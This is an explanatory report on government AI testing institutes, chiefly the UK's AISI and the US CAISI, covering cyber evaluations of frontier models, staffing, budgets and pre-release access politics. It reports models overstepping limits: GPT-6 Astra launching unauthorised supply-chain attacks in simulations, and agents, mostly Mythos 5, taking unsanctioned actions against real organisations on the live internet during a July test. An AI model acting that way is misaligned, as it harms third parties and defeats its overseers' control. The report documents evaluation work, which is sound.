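AISI has begun testing what models tend to do as well as what they can do. It examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that it would act against its users' intentions. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Question sets and hacking challenges would not reveal this kind of problem, because they only measure whether a model can do what testers ask.

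### Claude Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025.

The harder test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. Its 32 steps run from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

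Three successes in ten may sound unreliable, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is:

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

Ten attempts are too few to measure the 30% success rate precisely. Repeated attempts would also be riskier against a real company, whose staff might notice the first one and fix the weakness. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and it did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access.

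Other limits of the test could have made the model look weaker. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving at that point. In the April results, the model failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, The Decoder reported.

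OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level by the end of April. It finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today reports that it averaged 71.4% on the hardest capture-the-flag tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It solved one of these tasks in under 11 minutes, while a human expert might need about 12 hours. The gap between the two models is too small to rank them confidently, but their similar scores show that Anthropic was not the only developer whose model had reached this level.

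### An unplanned result in July

On 28 July 2026 AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and other models on a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these actions.

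AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they had not escaped from a closed environment. It had also turned off the developers' cyber filters. Both steps were common practice and were meant to let AISI measure the models' maximum ability. They made the test more realistic but also more dangerous. AISI has since changed its security arrangements, and it kept the internet off during the tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra that it published in December.

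### Zero Energy

Once models could take over a weakly defended network, AISI needed a harder one to tell the best models apart. It spent five months building one, called Zero Energy, with SpecterOps, an American security company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research parts, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for attacks on individual machines.

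The main difference from The Last Ones is that AISI did not plant a way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design and did not find a complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The models had to obtain a scrambled form of the research administrator's password. They started with no login details, and AISI told them the goal but not how to reach it.

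AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Mathur explained in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure makes the change more striking, because OpenAI had already rated that model "High"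 for cyber capability in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

The way the Astra models succeeded may matter more than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The behaviour suggests the models were doing original security research, which defenders cannot prepare for just by studying known attacks.

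This result has several important caveats, the most serious being a mistake by AISI. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers from the start, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no passwords, but the test does not show that they could have entered the network from outside. AISI plans to fix this and to test starting points both outside and inside the network in the next version.

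The network was also easier to attack than a well-run company's in some ways. It had automated protection, but no security team or AI system responded to what the models did. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords did not work well in the simulation, so AISI turned it off. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, real users or old equipment. Some of these differences could help an attacker and others could hinder one, so it is hard to say how much more difficult a real network would be to attack.

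AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the models as the public uses them (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026, abstract). A criminal would first have to get past the safeguards or steal the model. But AISI did not measure how much more the models could do with a skilled person directing them, and it believes better software or a bigger budget could improve their performance.

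In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. His assessment seems fair, because many real companies are less well protected than the fictional one.

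AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month, and AISI published its findings on 1 December. OpenAI could therefore learn the results before release, but companies that needed to improve their defences had to wait until afterwards.

Those companies may not have long to prepare for similar models without the safeguards. In July 2026 AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and CAISI also jointly assessed another open model, Kimi K3, that month and found that it trailed the leading American closed models. AISI warned that it could not predict from the July comparison how soon open models would match the more recent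 jumps in ability, including Mythos Preview's. Haigh nevertheless expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

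## What does it take to build a testing body?

To test frontier models, a government needs people skilled enough to work at a frontier company and enough money to hire them. It also needs computing power, test software, secure premises, and help from the parts of government that understand weapons and hacking. AISI has acquired all of these since 2023. CAISI has some highly regarded specialists but little money. The EU's AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack, but it hires specialists on contracts of at most six years.

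### Specialist staff

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the parent ministry of the AI Security Institute (AISI), had one AI researcher in June 2023. AISI reported that it had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026 counted over 100 technical staff at the institute. The total headcount is less clear, since AISI's job advertisements gave around 250 in March 2026 (*Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*) and about 200 in June (*Director AISI*). One figure may include contractors or people on loan.

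By either figure, a large share of the staff work outside research and engineering. They recruit, manage money, advise ministers and keep the institute's systems secure. This support helps the 100 or so specialists avoid delays, which matters when a researcher has two weeks with an unreleased model and could lose one of them waiting for permission to install software.

Most technical salaries at the AI Security Institute (AISI) fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*. Each combines a base salary with a "technical allowance", which at the top level are £74,605 and £70,395. Farrell (2026) explains in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that AISI can offer experts double the regular civil service salary because it counts the cost as research and development, a form of capital spending. British departments budget for capital separately from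 day-to-day costs, so the high salaries presumably don't reduce the money for ordinary civil servants. Oddly, a top researcher can earn £45,000 more than the lowest salary advertised for the institute's director.

Companies still pay far more. Many of AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile published in The Star. Some called their work a government "tour of duty", which suggests they do not expect to stay for a whole career. AISI attracts them partly with early access to new models, so recruiting would probably be harder if companies stopped sharing those models.

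AISI also had to hire faster. AI companies normally take a candidate from application to first day in a week, while the civil service usually has to hold an open competition. The solution, described in the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), was to exempt appointments from open competition. The law lets the commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, do this when the needs of the service justify it. AISI's ministry argued that it had to build the team quickly and could not find the skills elsewhere in government.

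The commission then tried "class approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people for certain types of role if it followed agreed steps, such as several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitored the appointments, raised the limit as AISI's reporting improved, and has since extended the approach to other organisations. It also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. These checks matter because people in a small specialist field could easily hire their friends.

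Security clearance is harder to speed up. AISI's technical staff need a basic check before they start, and the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check. It can consider researchers of any nationality, but GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* noted that long and restrictive vetting can prevent experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. These experts may therefore be unable to discuss how terrorists are trying to use AI models.

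### Money and computing power

DSIT (2025) allocated £66 million to AISI for the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million a year for the following four years, to maintain its current operations. Inflation would have reduced what this flat budget could buy as models were becoming harder to test. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread evenly over three years, the new money would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million.

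The technical team takes up less of the budget than its salaries suggest. A researcher at the middle level of the pay scale earns about £110,000, and the institute contributes 28.97% of the £61,620 base salary to a pension:

£110,000 + 0.2897 × £61,620 ≈ £128,000

A hundred such people would cost about £12.8 million a year before payroll taxes, roughly a fifth of £60 million. The rest has to cover other staff, premises, contractors, computing and research grants. AISI has more than £15 million for those grants.

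AISI also has priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers, a programme worth over £1.5 billion. It needs them mostly for its own research and for testing open-weight models, since closed models normally run on their developers' machines. Tests can be cheap to run. Twelve attempts on the Zero Energy network cost roughly $2,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra, but the network took five months to build. People who can design a test that will still be difficult for the next model are much scarcer than computer time.

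### Software, secure premises and borrowed expertise

AISI built Inspect, the program that runs and scores its tests, so that its testers would not have to write new software for every model. AISI made Inspect open source in May 2024. That November, AISI released dozens of ready-made tests for it and offered outsiders bounties for new tests and better agent software. Open code also lets other people find faults like those that affected some runs in the 2025 joint exercise. AISI can share the program while keeping its most sensitive tasks secret.

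A testing body needs secure premises to prevent theft of the companies' unreleased models and to protect the public from the tests. AISI employs its own security engineers, but in July 2026 agents it was testing took unauthorised action against real organisations. A laboratory that switches off a model's safeguards needs containment at least as good as the developer's, and containment is probably the easiest requirement for a new institute to underestimate.

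No testing body can employ an expert on every weapon and every type of network, so AISI relies on other parts of government for some of its expertise. Adam Beaumont, its interim director until this summer, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ's director joined AISI's advisory board, and the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, reviewed the design of Zero Energy. AISI also works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm.

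In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute saw the partnership with the laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI. The worry is reasonable, because an institute that helped the armed forces adopt a model would find it harder to judge that model neutrally. But AISI can hardly avoid working with such laboratories, since testers need to know which information would really help someone make a weapon, and most people who know this work for the state.

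### Close to the prime minister

AISI is a directorate of a ministry, so ministers control its budget and could reorganise or close it. But being inside government also means it can get the government to act quickly. Farrell points out that AISI published its cyber results for Claude Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and that the government sent business leaders an open letter about the danger two days later.

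For some time AISI also had a direct link to the prime minister through its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who was the prime minister's AI adviser. Leung stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute still has influence, since Andy Burnham relied on its advice when he called for international guardrails in November. Its new director, Henry de Zoete, is a long-standing government adviser who helped to set it up (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). But the link depends on individuals, and a future prime minister may be less interested.

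Parliament has had more trouble getting AISI's attention. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete in September that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for an answer. AISI then proposed a date during the party conference season, when MPs would be away. This was a minor failure, but MPs have few other ways to check AISI's work because AISI keeps a lot of its research private.

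### CAISI: good specialists, little money

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. That fits AISI's planned £60 million, or roughly $80 million. Transformer calculated that AISI receives almost six times as much as CAISI, a smaller gap because it counted half of a two-year, $10 million loan to CAISI from another federal fund. At AISI's cost per researcher, $10 million would pay for fewer than 60 people and leave nothing for computers or offices.

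CAISI's regular funding has not changed for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI needed more money to recruit talented people for tours of duty. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has introduced a bill to give CAISI a legal basis, thought it would eventually need about $100 million a year.

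Transformer reported the same month that CAISI nevertheless had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. It also noted that the developers' published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable (another Anthropic model) credited AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. This is only weak evidence that CAISI's testers are worse, because CAISI found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and a developer may leave government findings out of a public report, especially when they concern national security.

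CAISI makes up for its size partly by borrowing expertise. In November 2024 NIST announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, with CAISI as its chair. Its members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department's laboratories have expertise in nuclear weapons, for example, and the NSA, part of the Defense Department, has expertise in hacking. The Trump administration still expected CAISI to work closely with the three departments and the intelligence agencies when it renamed the institute in 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. This is sensible for a small body, but CAISI has to persuade much larger agencies to give it their time.

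CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

In October, CNA cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported in November that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought the change could bring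 CAISI more prominence and money.

AISI's experience partly supports the second group, because its closeness to the prime minister seems to have made it more effective. But AISI still publishes many of its results. As long as CAISI publishes none, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has softened CAISI's findings.

### The AI Office's contracts

The AI Office depends less on goodwill, since developers have legal duties towards it, but it needs experts who can judge what they submit. Farrell reports that its technology specialists work on contracts that the Commission renews each year, for up to six years. The post of lead scientific adviser, which opened for applications in late 2024, was still vacant in April 2026. Farrell thinks the job's heavy responsibility was the likely reason.

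Yearly renewal seems more damaging than the six-year limit. Few people in this field stay in one job for six years, and AISI's exemptions from open competition are also meant for fixed-term appointments. With yearly renewal, though, someone who leaves a company and moves to Brussels cannot count on a second year. Enforcement cases can also last for years, and the office will need people who remember how each one began. Farrell recommends permanent contracts, higher pay, and direct channels from the office's experts to the Commission's leaders, who are several levels above them.

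### Contractors and former company staff

The Commission is buying some of its expertise through a €9 million tender for outside evaluations. Contractors can work quickly and bring skills that a government needs only occasionally. When Scale AI announced its partnership with CAISI, it argued that an in-house testing operation would be costly, slow to build and unlikely to meet demand. Under Scale's plan, developers could pass its tests once and choose whether to share the results with institutes around the world.

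Scale had an obvious interest in this argument, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. A government that outsources all its testing also loses the ability to judge a contractor's work. AISI's arrangement with SpecterOps looks safer, because SpecterOps helped to build the network, while AISI ran the tests and published their faults.

Public testers have ties to the industry too. Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and AISI's chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford between them. Ian Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, The Star reported in May 2026. By selling, he gave up a potential gain of more than 200 times his money, before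 accounting for dilution from new shares.

A ban on such people would exclude many of those who know how frontier models work. Selling shares deals with one conflict of interest, but an employee who hopes to join a company later may still go easy on it. Matt Clifford, a former government AI adviser, joined Anthropic in 2026 while chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reported that he then resigned from ARIA over the conflict of interest, and that the safeguards meant to manage it had lasted five days. Clifford was not testing models, but an AISI researcher could face a similar temptation. Requiring testers to wait before joining a company they have assessed would help, but it would also make the job less attractive.

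The removal of Burns is a warning against going too far in excluding people who have worked at AI companies. CAISI lost a respected researcher, and Transformer reported that the administration acted partly out of hostility to Anthropic, his former employer.

### Dependence on developers

A testing body needs access to unreleased models, and funding cannot secure that access if a company doesn't want to share them. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back further models until American officials had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that AISI's work has depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and that Britain must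 protect both.

The companies also decide how much else AISI learns. AISI says it has privileged access to their development approaches, while The Star reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both accounts may be roughly right if companies discuss their safety methods but keep the details of training secret.

This dependence could make testers reluctant to criticise a company that might deny them access. AISI has still published unwelcome results, such as GPT-6 Astra's tendency to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, but outsiders cannot know what it has left unpublished.

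### Institutes in six other countries

Other governments have built smaller bodies, several of which mainly write guidance or support research. The division below is approximate, because Japan and Canada have also taken part in joint tests.

| Country | Where the institute sits | Part in joint tests | Main role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | University research centre | Led tests of agents for fraud and data leaks | Testing |
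| South Korea | State electronics research institute | Joined tests of safeguards in several languages | Testing and research |
| Australia | Industry ministry; opened in 2026 | Australian testers joined the 2025 cyber exercise | Testing, still new |
| Japan | Government IT agency | Helped to lead the language tests | Guidance, including guides to evaluation and red teaming |
| Canada | Industry ministry, with research partners | Joined the language tests | Research |
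| India | Network of universities and other partners | None | Research and guidance |

Even the institutes in the testing group do not have AISI's access. The Star reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. Australia's institute is based on AISI, and Leung visited the country to advise its leaders, but this does not oblige developers to give the institute models to test.

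### What can a smaller country do alone?

A smaller country can begin with a modest team. Fifteen researchers on AISI's middle salary would cost about £1.9 million a year, and Inspect is free. They could test open-weight models without asking anyone's permission, remove the safeguards and repeat the tests as often as they liked. If the gap in cyber skills that AISI measured between open-weight and closed models in July 2026 persists, these tests would show roughly what the best closed models could do half a year earlier. That is late, but still useful to a bank or hospital that has not yet improved its defences.

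The team could also test closed models once they are on sale, for example to check whether they refuse dangerous requests in the national language or how well they work with local software. Because the safeguards would be on, these tests would reveal less about the models' full abilities. The developer might mistake the testers for criminals and close their accounts, unless the team had arranged the tests with it beforehand.

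Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon is much harder to do alone. It requires cleared specialists and secure laboratories, and a large trial with human participants could use up a small institute's budget. A country without these resources would do better to employ a few people who can understand another institute's findings and explain them to its own hospitals and power companies. It is unlikely to get regular access to unreleased models unless it has something the developer wants, such as rare expertise or a large market, or an ally willing to share its results.

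## How far does voluntary access go?

The leading companies have mostly agreed to let AISI and CAISI test models before release, although no British or federal US law requires it. In 2026, the companies found that cooperating with testers did not protect them from other government powers, and AISI found that the US government could interrupt its access.

### Agreements with the two institutes

AISI's access dates from 2023, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised it to the institute's predecessor. It can cover more than one version of a model. In spring 2026 AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos Preview and then a newer one that Anthropic also gave to its partners. The newer version finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, up from three, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. If AISI had tested only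 the earlier version, it would have underestimated the model Anthropic's partners were using.

In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with CAISI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, CAISI would receive "major new models" before and after their public release and work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements, in close collaboration with AISI. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding. NIST's announcement doesn't define a major model, mention a minimum testing time, or give CAISI any say over the release date.

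On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its two older agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A Commerce Department spokesperson described those two partnerships as "ongoing", under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A new administration was therefore able to change the terms without going to Congress.

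The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month if it did all of them after the first memoranda. Meta was not among the five companies.

### From the May draft to Executive Order 14409

When CAISI announced the new agreements, the White House was already considering stronger options, including a formal government review of every new model before it reached the market. Claude Mythos had alarmed officials, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans*.

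The draft order that followed required a 90-day review, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. AI companies objected that this would slow innovation, put them at a disadvantage against Chinese rivals, and set a precedent for government control over releases. President Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he thought the order could weaken America's technological lead. On 2 June he signed a much narrower order without a ceremony.

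Section 3 of the order, which the White House published in full, deals with access to models:

- Officials develop the classified test of cyber capabilities that decides which models are "covered frontier models".
- Officials and developers design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners.
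- Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The order's 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, but many summaries, including the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, count them back from the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, the government could have the model from 1 September, 61 days before the public. If the 30 days were counted from the public release, its access would begin on 2 October, a day after the partners'. The difference matters most if the testers find something alarming, because in the second case outside companies would already be using the model. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gives the government three days is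 still within the framework.

The ban on licensing limits what officials can do under section 3 but does not affect any powers they have under other laws. Under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer that hands over a model would therefore need a separate agreement to hold officials to the 30 days or to the promised confidentiality.

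The order also moved the work away from CAISI. In May, NIST had called CAISI the industry's primary point of contact for testing. Four weeks later, the order put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge and required them only to consult the head of NIST. A developer may now have to deal with two sets of government testers, one of them in an intelligence agency. This arrangement has also drawn criticism.

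### Export controls after a voluntary test

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable has strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of companies and agencies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

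Three days after the release, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department's letter did not explain the security concern, which turned out to be that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

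Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the discovery. CAISI might have settled the question in public, but that month the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account. Anthropic says it trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests, and that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. This voluntary test after the ban probably helped to end it, although the voluntary tests before release had not prevented it.

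The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). In a letter to the company, he said it had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models and to report malicious activity (Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). The same day, Anthropic publicly promised American officials earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security and to those models' safeguards, as well as help from its engineers and a large allocation of computing power. No law required these commitments, but Anthropic was negotiating while its two best models were unavailable to most customers.

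The White House then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, while the controls were still in place. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety tests but disliked "the government picking the customers".

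In July the administration opened Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. The order gave it no role in choosing who could use a model. But CNBC's sources said the companies would now need government approval for their lists of partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official replied that participation was voluntary and that the government did not provide approvals for releases. The official's statement is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's description of what had happened to Fable.

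### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the order's voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. On 4 August officials discussed the review process with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

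The framework applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), although the order does not distinguish between closed and open models. The likely motive is to keep American open-weight developers competitive with Chinese ones. From a tester's point of view the exemption is backwards, since a developer cannot recall an open model once it is released. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, objected to the effect on the companies still covered. He wrote that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of firms, which still have no predictable process set out in law.

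There may be good reasons to keep test questions secret, but it is harder to justify secrecy about how long the government may keep a model, which officials see it, or what happens when they dislike the results. Without knowing these terms, neither the company nor the public can tell what the company is volunteering for.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short voluntary agreement on how companies should control their frontier models. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of controls:

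- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

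The Accord goes further than CAISI's agreements in one respect: its controls start during training, so they could catch problems in a model that a company uses internally and never releases. But none of its four layers requires a company to give government testers access. The only outside check is an auditor, and the text does not settle who chooses the auditor or what standards apply. If companies pick and pay their own auditors, they will have some room to pick lenient ones. The Accord also has no penalties, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted.

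Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026). The Accord's text leaves open turning the steps into law later. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before, which is some evidence that companies do police themselves (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). But several signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, so those companies' existing controls had not been enough.

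Trump soon set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to recommend a federal response, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. On 9 October, the Force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The wording suggests a duty, although the earlier Accord created no legal requirements.

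### How AISI lost access and regained it

Before Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only, it let American organisations test the model but not AISI. It was the first Anthropic model that AISI had not tested before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

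On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (republished by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. According to ITPro, a senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

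It is not clear whether the same request explains the decision on Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it does, while Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave no explanation. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. That would be odd if Washington had already told both companies to share nothing, but American agencies may have finished with Astra sooner. Anthropic may also have acted on its own, after losing two models to export controls less than three months earlier.

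It is reasonable for the US government to want access first. If a new model can find flaws in the government's software, officials will want to fix them before anyone else has the model, even an ally. Going second would do AISI little harm if the developer also waited for AISI's tests before releasing the model. But Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were already on sale when the news broke, so AISI seems to have missed its chance to test them before release.

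The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, announced the next day that AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. He also said AISI had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine). In November AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it.

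The interruption lasted about six weeks from the launch of Mythos 5.1. The access depends on diplomacy. Narayan said that a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough. Asked whether it would last, he said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

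### Why do companies comply?

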